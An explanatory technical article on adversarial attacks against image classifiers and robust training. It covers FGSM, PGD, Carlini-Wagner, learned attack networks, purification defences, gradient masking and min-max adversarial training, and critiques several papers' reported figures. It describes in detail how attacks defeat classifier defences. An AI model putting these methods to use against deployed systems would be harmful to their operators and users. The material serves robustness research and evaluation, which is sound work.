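# Learned adversarial attacks and robust training as dual problems

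## Adversarial examples, attacks and robust training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The input is usually an image, which looks the same to a person after the change but which the model puts in another class, often with high confidence. Adversarial machine learning includes the study of such inputs and of ways to make models withstand them. The field's early cases were spam filters. In January 2004 John Graham-Cumming showed that one trainable spam filter could defeat another by learning which words to add to a message. About ten years later, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same weakness in the neural networks that had recently become the leading method for image recognition, and named these inputs adversarial examples.

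### Classifiers and their losses

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as a list of pixel intensities between 0 and 1, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A neural network first computes a score, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the network returns the label with the highest probability. The logits depend on the network's weights $\theta$, which are set during training.

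Training needs a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is small when the model gives the true label $y$ a high probability and large when it does not. The most common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the model's probability for $y$. It is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.69 when it is one half, and grows without limit as it approaches 0. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$, moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

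An attack can use the same machinery as training. In the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (2018), Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues explain that training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. They also argue that a successful attack should not be very surprising, because standard training aims for a low average loss on inputs drawn from some distribution and does not account for the worst input near each one.

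Random noise harms a classifier much less than smaller, deliberate changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels. The digits became hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of the networks they targeted to zero. The changes also worked, to a degree, on other models. Examples built against a heavily regularised linear classifier, with an average distortion of 0.14, caused errors on 48% of images in a small neural network. Random noise of twice that size caused errors on 5%. The rates varied a lot between pairs of models, and some were as low as 2%.

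### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

"Slightly" needs a definition, or the attacker could simply swap the picture for another one. The perturbation set is the set of changes $\delta$ that the attacker is allowed to add to $x$. Researchers usually define it by a budget $\varepsilon$ and a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. A budget of $\varepsilon$ lets the attacker alter every pixel, each by at most $\varepsilon$.
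- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

The choice of norm determines which perturbations are allowed. Shifting every pixel of a 784-pixel MNIST image by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 78.4 in ℓ1. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1 in all three. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 therefore allows the first change and forbids the second, while an ℓ1 budget of 1 does the opposite. None of these norms faithfully measures what people see. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and use norms because earlier work did. A small rotation of the image, which no viewer would object to, can be a very large change in all three norms.

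Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has full access to its weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Because adversarial examples can carry over between models, a black-box attacker can train a substitute model, use its gradients to craft an attack, and try the result on the real target. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls black-box attacks the most practical kind. It justifies the strong assumptions of the white-box setting as a way to test models against the worst-case adversary.

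### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. This figure depends on the strength of the attack, because a weak attack misses adversarial examples that exist and overestimates robust accuracy.

Nguyen, Wang and Sinha (2017), in *A Learning and Masking Approach to Secure Learning*, define robustness as the probability that an input falls outside the exploitable space, which consists of the inputs the classifier gets wrong and every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of them. An attacker can use misclassified inputs unchanged, so robustness in this sense can never exceed clean accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues point out that testing on attacked images gives the right figure only if the attack finds every input that a permitted change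 could cause the classifier to get wrong. If a classifier were wrong at one isolated point in a continuous space, for example, every input within $\varepsilon$ of that point would be exploitable, but a practical attack might never find the point.

Carlini and Wagner describe a successful attack as giving an upper bound on robustness. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no change in the perturbation set alters the model's answer, and this is much harder to get. Most defences don't have one. According to NIST, they tend to be empirical, used because they appear to work.

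### Three standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Close to $x$ the loss is roughly a linear function of the change, $L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If no pixel may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the best choice is to move each one by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction in which its gradient points:

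$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

FGSM takes one gradient computation. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, it made an undefended neural network misclassify 89.4% of the test images. The attacker wants to increase the number of errors, but that number is flat almost everywhere as a function of the input, so it has no useful gradient. FGSM therefore increases the cross-entropy, a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss.

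Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the single leap with many small steps of size $\alpha$, and recomputes the gradient at each new position. After every step it puts any pixel that has strayed too far back on the edge of the allowed range:

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big),\; x-\varepsilon,\; x+\varepsilon\Big)$$

Because a network's loss surface is curved, an attack that follows it in small steps usually reaches a higher loss than one that takes a single long step along the initial slope. Restarting from several random points inside the perturbation set helps further. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested a single MNIST network, trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, against attacks of increasing strength. Its clean accuracy was 98.8%.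 Its robust accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the corresponding network fell from 87.3% on clean images to 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. These figures are old, but they show that a network's measured robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack used to test it.

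The Carlini-Wagner attack asks a different question. FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the highest loss within it; Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest change that produces an error at all, and in particular an error of the attacker's choosing, a target label $t$. The requirement "the model must answer $t$" is awkward for gradient methods, so they replace it with a function $f$ that is zero or below exactly when the model does answer $t$. Their preferred $f$ compares the highest score among the other labels with the score of $t$. The attack then minimises

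$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

over changes that leave a valid image. The constant $c$ sets how much the error is worth relative to the size of the change. In their MNIST test the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger changes than necessary. They therefore search for the smallest $c$ that works, in 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient steps each, which makes the attack far slower than FGSM.

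The extra effort mattered against defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. It had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks found adversarial examples for every image tested, which showed that the 0.5% rate was due to the weakness of the earlier attacks, not a lack of adversarial examples.

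### A linear classifier worked by hand

A linear classifier is simple enough to work through by hand. It computes the score $w \cdot x$ and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. With weights $w = (2, -1)$, the input $x = (1, 0.5)$ has a score of 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. The true label is +1, so the classifier is correct.

An ℓ∞ attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ minimizes the score. The first weight is positive, so the attacker lowers the first coordinate by $\varepsilon$, which reduces the score by $2\varepsilon$. The second weight is negative, so the attacker raises the second coordinate by $\varepsilon$, which reduces the score by another $\varepsilon$. The total reduction is $\varepsilon(|2| + |-1|) = 3\varepsilon$.

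| Budget ε | Attacked input | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | +1, correct |
| 0.3 | (0.7, 0.8) | 0.6 | +1, correct |
| 0.6 | (0.4, 1.1) | −0.3 | −1, wrong |

The classifier's answer changes once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.5. FGSM finds this attack because, for a linear classifier, its straight-line approximation gives the best direction at every distance.

The best attack on the same point depends on the norm. An ℓ2 attacker moves straight towards the line where the score is zero and lowers the score by $\varepsilon\sqrt{2^2+1^2} \approx 2.24\varepsilon$, so the answer flips when $\varepsilon$ is just over 0.67. A Carlini-Wagner attack in the ℓ2 norm would search for this same distance. An ℓ1 attacker does best by putting the whole perturbation on the coordinate with the largest weight, which lowers the score by $2\varepsilon$, so flipping the answer takes an $\varepsilon$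 above 0.75.

The attacker needs a large budget when there are two coordinates but only a tiny one when there are many, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples in general. If there are $n$ weights of average size $m$, the ℓ∞ attack moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$, so the damage grows with the number of pixels even though the budget per pixel stays the same. Random noise has a much smaller effect because its shifts mostly cancel. For 784 weights of equal size, random shifts of ±$\varepsilon$ typically move the score by about $28\varepsilon m$ (28 is the square root of 784), while the deliberate attack moves it by $784\varepsilon m$. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. They suspect that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason,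 since their designers keep them close to linear to make them easy to train.

### Two learning problems, and three meanings of "dual"

One learning problem in this set-up is to fit an attacker to a fixed classifier. In the linear example, the solution for every input with the label +1 is to subtract $\varepsilon$ from each coordinate with a positive weight and add $\varepsilon$ to each coordinate with a negative weight. A neural network's gradient differs from input to input, so no single rule works for all of them. Instead, one can either run an attack such as PGD on each image or train a second network, a learned attacker, to output the altered images directly.

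The other problem is to fit a classifier to an attacker. Suppose the weights in the example were $(2, 0)$ instead. The score of the clean input would be 2, the ℓ∞ attacker could lower it by only $2\varepsilon$, and the prediction would stay correct until $\varepsilon$ reached 1. No other weights protect this one point better. A real classifier has to classify thousands of points with the same weights, and each change to the weights also changes the best attack (against $(2, 0)$, moving the second coordinate has no effect). Adversarial training therefore keeps generating new attacks against the current weights. It is usually posed as a min-max problem, in which training minimises the highest loss that the attacker can reach.

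Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early demonstration of adversarial training, using a loss that weighted clean images and fresh FGSM examples equally. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left it at 86% to 90%, so the benefit came from the attacker's choice of perturbation. The 17.9% covers only FGSM, the attack used in training, and the stronger attacks above could well have caused more errors.

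The word "dual", which people use to describe learned adversarial attacks and robust training, has three meanings in this subject, and a theorem about one may not help with another.

- The same set-up with its goal reversed: Nguyen and colleagues train a network to push inputs into the region that the classifier gets wrong, then train a similar network to bring them back out, and call the second task the dual of the first.
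- The same game with the order of play reversed: either the classifier commits itself first and the attacker responds, or the attacker commits first and the classifier responds.
- Lagrangian duality, in which constraints become prices: a hard limit gives way to a charge for exceeding it, much as $c$ in the Carlini-Wagner attack puts a price on failing to cause the error.

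## Training one network to attack and another to undo the attack

Most of the computation for a learned attacker happens during training, after which it needs only one pass through a network for each image, unlike PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack. Nguyen and colleagues trained such an attacker and its dual, a network that undoes attacks, using almost the same loss for both.

### The attack network

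Both networks are autoencoders, which take in an image, put out another of the same size, and normally learn to reproduce their input. Nguyen and colleagues turned one into an attacker by changing its loss. For an image $x$ with true label $y$, the attack network $A$ outputs $x' = A(x)$, and training minimises

$$\alpha \, d_{\text{in}}(x, x') - d_{\text{out}}\big(y, C(x')\big)$$

Here $d_{\text{in}}$ is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and $d_{\text{out}}$ is the distance between the classifier's probabilities for $x'$ and the ideal answer, which puts probability 1 on $y$. Because of the minus sign, a wrong answer lowers the loss. The gradient passes back through the classifier $C$ but changes only the weights of $A$. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes distortion, similar to the penalties in Lagrangian duality. Nguyen and colleagues found a value for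 it by a simple search.

Of the several functions tried for $d_{\text{out}}$, the sum of absolute differences worked best. If the classifier gives the true label probability $p$, that label contributes $1-p$ to the sum and the other labels together contribute the same amount, so the total is $2(1-p)$ and never exceeds 2. This limit may be why it worked. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an attacker that maximised it could keep lowering its own loss on images the classifier already got wrong.

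A targeted version aims at a chosen wrong label $t$. It replaces $y$ with $t$ and puts a plus sign in front of $d_{\text{out}}$, so the loss falls as the classifier's output approaches $t$. Nguyen and colleagues trained one such network per label and kept whichever output changed the image least. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under each attack and the distortion, which is the average ℓ2 distance between original and attacked images.

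| Attack | MNIST accuracy | MNIST distortion | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.45% | – | 84.59% | – |
| FGSM | 0.72% | 14.99 | 4.21% | 10.03 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.03% | 1.51 | 0% | 0.18 |
| Attack network, untargeted | 1.65% | 4.43 | 6.16% | 2.57 |
| Attack network, targeted | 0.0% | 4.34 | 8.21% | 3.01 |

The attack network fools the classifier nearly as often as Carlini-Wagner does, but the untargeted version needs changes about 3 times as large on MNIST and 14 times as large on CIFAR-10. The changes are larger because the network applies one function to all images instead of running a long search on each one.

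The comparison with FGSM is less reliable because the reported numbers are inconsistent. Nguyen and colleagues give FGSM's budget on MNIST as $\varepsilon = 0.03$. A change of 0.03 in each of 784 pixels has a length of 0.03 × 28 = 0.84, not the reported 14.99. Reaching 14.99 would take a budget of at least 0.53 per pixel, which is enough to turn every digit into the same grey square. The CIFAR-10 figure has the same problem (0.01 per pixel comes to about 0.55, not 10.03), and elsewhere the paper lists a distortion of 4.55 for the same attacked MNIST images. The results show that a network can learn to fool a fixed classifier, but they are poor evidence that it does so with less noticeable changes than FGSM.

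### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Shumeet Baluja and Ian Fischer at Google had the same idea independently at about the same time. Their paper *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017) also trains a network to minimise a weighted sum of an input term and an output term, but defines the output term differently. They take the classifier's probabilities for the clean image, set the target label's probability to 1.5 times the highest one, and rescale the list to add up to one. The attacking network is trained to make the classifier output this edited list. If the classifier ranks the labels for an image of a 3 as 3, 8, 5 and so on, the network aimed at 7 should produce the ranking 7, 3, 8, 5. Keeping the other labels in order was meant to keep the changes to the image small. The method uses the classifier's own outputs instead of true labels, so the attacking network can be trained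 on unlabelled images.

On MNIST, they trained one network for each target digit. As they cut the weight on the input term from 0.010 to 0.005 and then 0.001, the success rate of their simplest architecture rose from 69.1% to 84.1% and then 95.9%, but the digits looked less and less like the originals.

These attackers work much less well on classifiers they were not trained against. A network that hit its target about 80% of the time on the classifier it was trained against did so only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time on four others. The rate was 15.7% on one of those four that differed from the original classifier only in its random starting weights. An attacker trained against three classifiers at once transferred better, succeeding 82.7% to 93.6% of the time on those three and 34.7% and 64.1% of the time on the two it was not trained against.

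For robust training this is a difficulty, because a learned attacker can soon be out of date. Baluja and Fischer propose to train a set of attackers against a snapshot of the classifier, mix their outputs into its training data, and replace any attacker that stops succeeding, which comes close to training attacker and classifier together. The plan is affordable, since their attackers against a large ImageNet classifier took hours to train and the classifier had taken weeks. (ImageNet is a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.)

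They also expected learned attackers to supply more varied examples than gradient attacks do, but the variety they show is mostly between attackers with different architectures and targets. One of their ImageNet networks learnt to add roughly the same faint football to every picture, and a classifier trained against it alone might learn little more than to ignore the football.

Other researchers soon had similar success against fixed classifiers. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes an attacker network by Hayes and Danezis that cut classification accuracy from 99.4% to 0.77% on MNIST and from 91.4% to 6.8% on CIFAR-10.

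### The defence as an inverse map

Nguyen and colleagues picture an attack as a map $F$ on the distribution of images. Clean images go in, and what comes out lies almost entirely in the region that the classifier gets wrong. The defence is a network $D$ that maps them back, which they write as $F^{-1}$. It sits in front of the classifier, so the defended system computes $C(D(x))$ and $C$ itself never changes. Its loss is

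$$\alpha \, d_{\text{in}}\big(x, D(x')\big) + d_{\text{out}}\big(y, C(D(x'))\big)$$

These are the attacker's two terms with the sign of the second reversed. In the experiments, $\alpha$ is 1 and $d_{\text{out}}$ is cross-entropy. Half of the training inputs $x'$ are attacked images and half are clean images, which $D$ should leave nearly unchanged. Any attack can be used, because it only supplies training images.

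$D$ is an inverse of $F$ only in a loose sense, since it can return any image near the original that $C$ classifies correctly. More importantly, $F$ represents one attack on one classifier. Once $D$ is added, the combined system makes its own mistakes, and an attacker can compute a new map against it.

A defence network trained on FGSM examples raised accuracy on those examples to 88.5%, but accuracy was only 13.75% when Nguyen and colleagues ran FGSM again against the combined system. With a defence network trained on Carlini-Wagner examples, accuracy was 95.42% on the old examples and 0.14% on new ones.

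They responded by repeating the process. In each round they attacked the current system, added the new attacked images and another copy of the clean data to all the earlier attacked images, and trained a new defence network on the combined set.

| Round | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under fresh FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 99.36% | 0.72% |
| 1 | 97.70% | 13.70% |
| 2 | 97.61% | 24.86% |
| 3 | 97.95% | 43.39% |
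| 4 | 97.79% | 52.88% |
| 5 | 97.77% | 56.57% |

Nguyen and colleagues stopped once a round took more than 24 hours, by which time the gains were shrinking. On CIFAR-10, the method required too much computation within two rounds. Repeated rounds made hardly any difference against the Carlini-Wagner attack. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an attack with such small changes reveals only a small part of the region where the classifier is wrong, so correcting the whole region would take a huge number of rounds.

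The 56.57% accuracy may also overstate the defence's robustness. If the FGSM distortions in the paper are right, the budget was large enough to turn every digit into the same grey square. A fixed classifier gives that square one answer, which is right for about one digit in ten, so its true robust accuracy at that budget could not be much above 10%. The rest of the 56.57% would be due to FGSM's weakness as an attack. If the stated budget of 0.03 is right instead, the figure is only an upper bound, because FGSM is a single-step attack. The defence experiments use FGSM and Carlini-Wagner, and none of them trains the defence network against the paper's own attack network.

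### What the two lemmas prove

Nguyen and colleagues support the method with two lemmas. One covers a single round. If the defence network repairs at least some of the attacked images and never spoils an input that the classifier already got right, then the defended system's errors are a strict subset of the original classifier's errors. The proof is short, because the first condition removes some old errors and the second rules out new ones.

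The assumption that the defence does not spoil inputs fails in the paper's data. Clean accuracy fell from 99.36% to 97.70% in the first round, so the defence must have spoiled at least 166 of the 10,000 test digits.

Even if the assumptions held, the conclusion would be weak. It doesn't quantify the improvement, so removing a single error would satisfy it. It also concerns only the set of errors, whereas robustness depends on every input within $\varepsilon$ of an error. Suppose the errors lie 0.1 apart along a line and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. A defence that removed every second error would satisfy the lemma, but an attacker could still reach an error from every point on the line.

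The other lemma extends the argument to repeated rounds. It adds the assumption of "good memory", which means that each new defence network repairs everything the last one did and more. The lemma's conclusion, that the errors shrink with every round, nearly restates this assumption. If both assumptions held, clean accuracy could never drop from one round to the next, but after the first round it dropped in three of the next four, by 0.02 to 0.16 percentage points.

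A separate theorem in the paper gives conditions under which ordinary accuracy would guarantee robustness. If the classifier's errors lie where data are rare, and the density of the data changes gradually across inputs, then data must also be rare near the errors, so an attacker has few inputs to exploit. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the density of real images probably changes abruptly, which is a reason not to expect an accurate classifier to be robust as well.

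### Noise on the outputs, and gradient masking

The paper also proposes a defence against attacks that make small changes, which adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of the classifier's logits. Clean accuracy on MNIST stayed at 99.36%. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy rose from almost nothing to 93.60% on MNIST and reached 77.70% on CIFAR-10. Under FGSM, accuracy on MNIST was 0.74%, about the same as with no defence.

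The two attacks fare so differently because FGSM needs little besides the slope of the logits. The noise doesn't depend on the input, so it leaves that slope unchanged. Carlini-Wagner, however, has to find the exact point where the classification changes. Random noise in the logits can make an image look like a success when it is still on the correct side of that boundary. Carlini-Wagner keeps the smallest apparent success from thousands of tries, so it tends to select these false successes.

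An attacker can average the noise away. When Nguyen and colleagues tried this, accuracy was still 95.14% with 500 outputs averaged and 82.07% with 5,000, and they concluded that averaging does not work very well. But the noise left in a mean of 5,000 outputs has a standard deviation of only 0.014, so this attacker sees the logits almost exactly. The attack can still fail at test time, because fresh noise will often return an image that has barely crossed the decision boundary to its true label. The attacker can push the image further across by using the optional margin in the Carlini-Wagner loss, which sets how far the wrong label's logit must exceed the true label's. With a margin of 5, fresh noise would restore the true label about once in 5,000 tries. Nguyen and colleagues report no attack of this kind, so their 82.07% is another upper bound on robust accuracy.

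As with defensive distillation, the adversarial examples still exist, but the attack fails to find them. This problem is called gradient masking because such defences usually deprive the attack of useful gradients. Strictly speaking, the logit noise hides the position of the decision boundary more than the gradient, but it also makes the network seem more robust than it is.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common it was. They took nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, all of them claiming to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits that each defence's own designers had set. Masking came from three sources, and each had its own remedy:

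- Some defences include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values. The attack runs this step as normal on the way forward and puts a smooth approximation in its place when it computes the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. If the step changes the image very little, the approximation can simply be "no change at all".
- Some defences are random, so that a single gradient is unreliable. The attack averages the gradient over many random draws, a method known as expectation over transformation, or EOT. One defence that switched off neurons at random had been tested only with single gradient steps, and averaging ten draws per step reduced its accuracy to 0%.
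- Some defences run a long loop before they classify, and the gradient vanishes or explodes on its way back through the loop. The attack rewrites the problem in other variables so that it can avoid the loop.

Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs. Masking is likely if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, if random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, if a larger budget does not help the attacker, or if an attack with no limit on its changes succeeds less than 100% of the time. The logit-noise defence shows at least the last sign, because the Carlini-Wagner attack has no such limit and still failed on more than nine images in ten. Carlini-Wagner also did far worse than one-step FGSM, but this is weaker evidence because FGSM made much larger changes.

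Masking can spoil robust training as well as testing. One of the nine defences re-encoded each pixel as a string of zeros and ones and used adversarial training with an attack built for the encoding. Its designers reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. BPDA reduced that to 30%, whereas adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% under the same researchers' attacks. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network learnt to resist only weak attacks.

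Since then, researchers have expected a new defence to be tested against an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Nguyen and colleagues partly met this expectation by rerunning FGSM on each defended system.

### Cleaning the input

The defence network of Nguyen and colleagues is one of several that clean an image before passing it to an unchanged classifier. Three others from the same period differ mainly in how they learn what a clean image looks like.

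Meng and Chen's *MagNet* (2017) uses autoencoders trained only on normal images. A detector rejects any input that its autoencoder reproduces badly, and a reformer passes the remaining inputs through another autoencoder, which should move them closer to the normal images. Because the training uses no attacks, Meng and Chen hoped that the defence would work against any attack. They claimed robustness only against an attacker who knows the classifier and knows that MagNet is in use, but not MagNet's weights.

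APE-GAN is closer to the defence network because its cleaner trains on FGSM examples and learns to make them look unattacked. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones.

In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) also use a GAN, but train it only on normal images. Its generator $G$ turns a short list of random numbers $z$ into an image. To classify $x$, the defence searches for the $z$ that makes $G(z)$ as close as possible to $x$, taking 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starts, and passes $G(z)$ to the classifier. It relies on the generator being unable to reproduce the adversarial change. On four MNIST classifiers, they reported accuracies of 91.6% to 98.9% under a white-box Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 2.1% to 3.8% for MagNet. They attributed this partly to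 the attacker having to differentiate through every step of the search, which in hindsight describes gradient masking.

All three did badly against attacks designed for them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked MagNet without using its weights, which MagNet assumes are secret. They trained 32 autoencoders, searched for images that fooled the classifier through all of them, and tested those images on a separately trained MagNet. The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. MagNet only raised the average change the attack made to an image from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

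For APE-GAN, they only included the cleaner in the function that the attack differentiates, and the attack succeeded every time. The attacked images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals, and the "repaired" images were 5.8 away, so the attack had found inputs that made the cleaner add damage. Because the cleaner is also a neural network, an attacker with access to it can exploit its errors as well as the classifier's.

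Defense-GAN resisted attack better. Athalye and colleagues noticed the warning sign in its designers' tests, where a Carlini-Wagner attack with no limit on distortion fooled the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time. They searched over $z$ directly and, for every image they tried, found an adversarial example among the generator's outputs, with changes about 1.5 times as large as an undefended classifier required. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave these images unchanged, and the classifier would still get them wrong. The real version's search is imperfect and alters them slightly, so they attacked it with BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 55%. The accuracy of PixelDefend, a similar defence, fell from a claimed 46% to 9% on CIFAR-10. These results undermine the assumption behind cleaning, that adversarial examples lie outside the set of natural-looking images and that moving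 an input back into the set makes it harmless.

### Diffusion models as cleaners

Interest in cleaning attacked inputs revived with diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise step by step. DiffPure, the best-known defence of this kind, adds random noise to the input, which should mask the attacker's change, and then uses a diffusion model to remove noise until the picture is clean. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 70.64%, without retraining the classifier.

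Diffusion-based purification is hard to test properly because the process is random and the gradient has to pass back through a long chain of steps. Both problems were familiar by 2018. Many earlier tests avoided computing the full gradient by using BPDA with the cleaner treated as "no change". *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this shortcut works on blurring and JPEG compression but fails on diffusion models because they alter even clean images a good deal. Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned both the shortcut and the gradient method used for DiffPure. With full gradients, averaged over random draws, DiffPure's estimated robust accuracy dropped to 46.84%. Li and colleagues ran a similar attack in *ADBM* (2024) and got 45.83%.

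The figure falls further, to 16.8%, when the attacker also knows the random draws that the defence will use. The fairness of this test is disputed. Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know only the distribution of the randomness, and a defender who can keep the draws secret can arguably cite the higher figure.

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, separate the two effects. When they fixed the random draws, the model pulled neighbouring images together, shrinking the radius of a set of perturbed images from 1.00 to 0.24. They count this compression as real robustness and the rest as gradient masking by randomness, which averaging did not remove in their experiments. They also found that, contrary to common belief, the model moved attacked images further from the originals. With DiffPure's kind of random sampling, the average distance rose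 from 1.08 to 3.64. So the best cleaners do not compute anything like $F^{-1}$ either. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise finds that they mostly smooth or redirect the attacker's change and seldom reverse it.

Randomness protects even less if the attacker can try again. Suppose an attacked image fools the system on 20% of draws. The defence has an 80% chance of surviving one submission, but only about an 11% chance of surviving ten. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests that submit each image once understate this risk. It also finds that averaging gradients over all draws can weaken an attack, and it targets the vulnerable draws instead. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) argues that gradient attacks on such a system act mainly on the diffusion model, steering it towards images that the classifier gets wrong, much as Carlini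 and Wagner had seen with APE-GAN. It attributes the earlier high scores to inaccurate gradients and single-submission tests, and concludes that the defence collapses once both are corrected.

These attacks take so much computation that they are tested on few images. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on 64 correctly classified images that took two days on two data-centre processors. Only nine of the images (14.1%) remained correctly classified throughout 100 steps of PGD. An attack on the same defence that needed less computation, using BPDA with a different approximation, had left accuracy at 69%. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a newer diffusion cleaner, reports robust accuracy on 512 test images under PGD with gradients averaged over 20 draws. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about four percentage points either way. If Yuezhang and Wei are right that averaging doesn't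 remove the masking, the result will also overstate the defence's robustness.

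## Robust training as min-max optimisation

Unlike Nguyen and colleagues' rounds of attack and repair, min-max training minimises a single quantity, the loss under the worst permitted change. It also updates the classifier's own weights after every small batch of attacks.

### The worst-case objective

Robust optimisation is the branch of mathematics for decisions that depend on numbers nobody knows exactly. An engineer who can't predict the load on a bridge can define the set of loads it could face, called the uncertainty set, and require the design to withstand all of them. The underlying rule, which goes back to work the statistician Abraham Wald began in 1939, is to choose the decision whose worst outcome is least bad.

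Mądry and colleagues apply Wald's rule to classifiers. The decision is the choice of weights, and the uncertainty set is the perturbation set $S$. Suppose classifier A has a loss of 0.1 on an unaltered image and 2.3 on the worst altered version, while classifier B has 0.4 and 0.9. Ordinary training prefers A and Wald's rule prefers B. Averaging the worst case over all images gives the objective

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

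The maximum is inside the average because the attacker knows the weights and picks a separate change for each image. This maximisation is the inner problem, which FGSM and PGD both solve approximately. The outer problem is choosing the weights. Two papers from 2015 had already posed the task this way, but they used only single-step attacks.

A low value of the objective limits how many inputs can have adversarial examples. When a classifier gets an input wrong, the true label's probability is at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least 0.69. If the average worst-case loss were 0.07, at most about one input in ten could have an adversarial example. This bound holds only if the worst-case loss is the true maximum, which PGD may not reach.

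### Adversarial training with PGD

Mądry and colleagues' training procedure repeats four steps:

1. Draw a small batch of training images and move each one to a random point in its perturbation set.
2. With the weights fixed, take several PGD steps that raise the loss on each image.
3. With the attacked images fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small step against that gradient.

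For MNIST, Madry et al. used 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, with pixels scaled from 0 to 255, they used 7 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, so each batch needs eight gradient computations instead of one. They ran each attack from a single random starting point, since an image gets a new one each time it reappears in training.

The quality of the inner solution matters a great deal. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 for one architecture trained in three ways.

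| Training images | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 20 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

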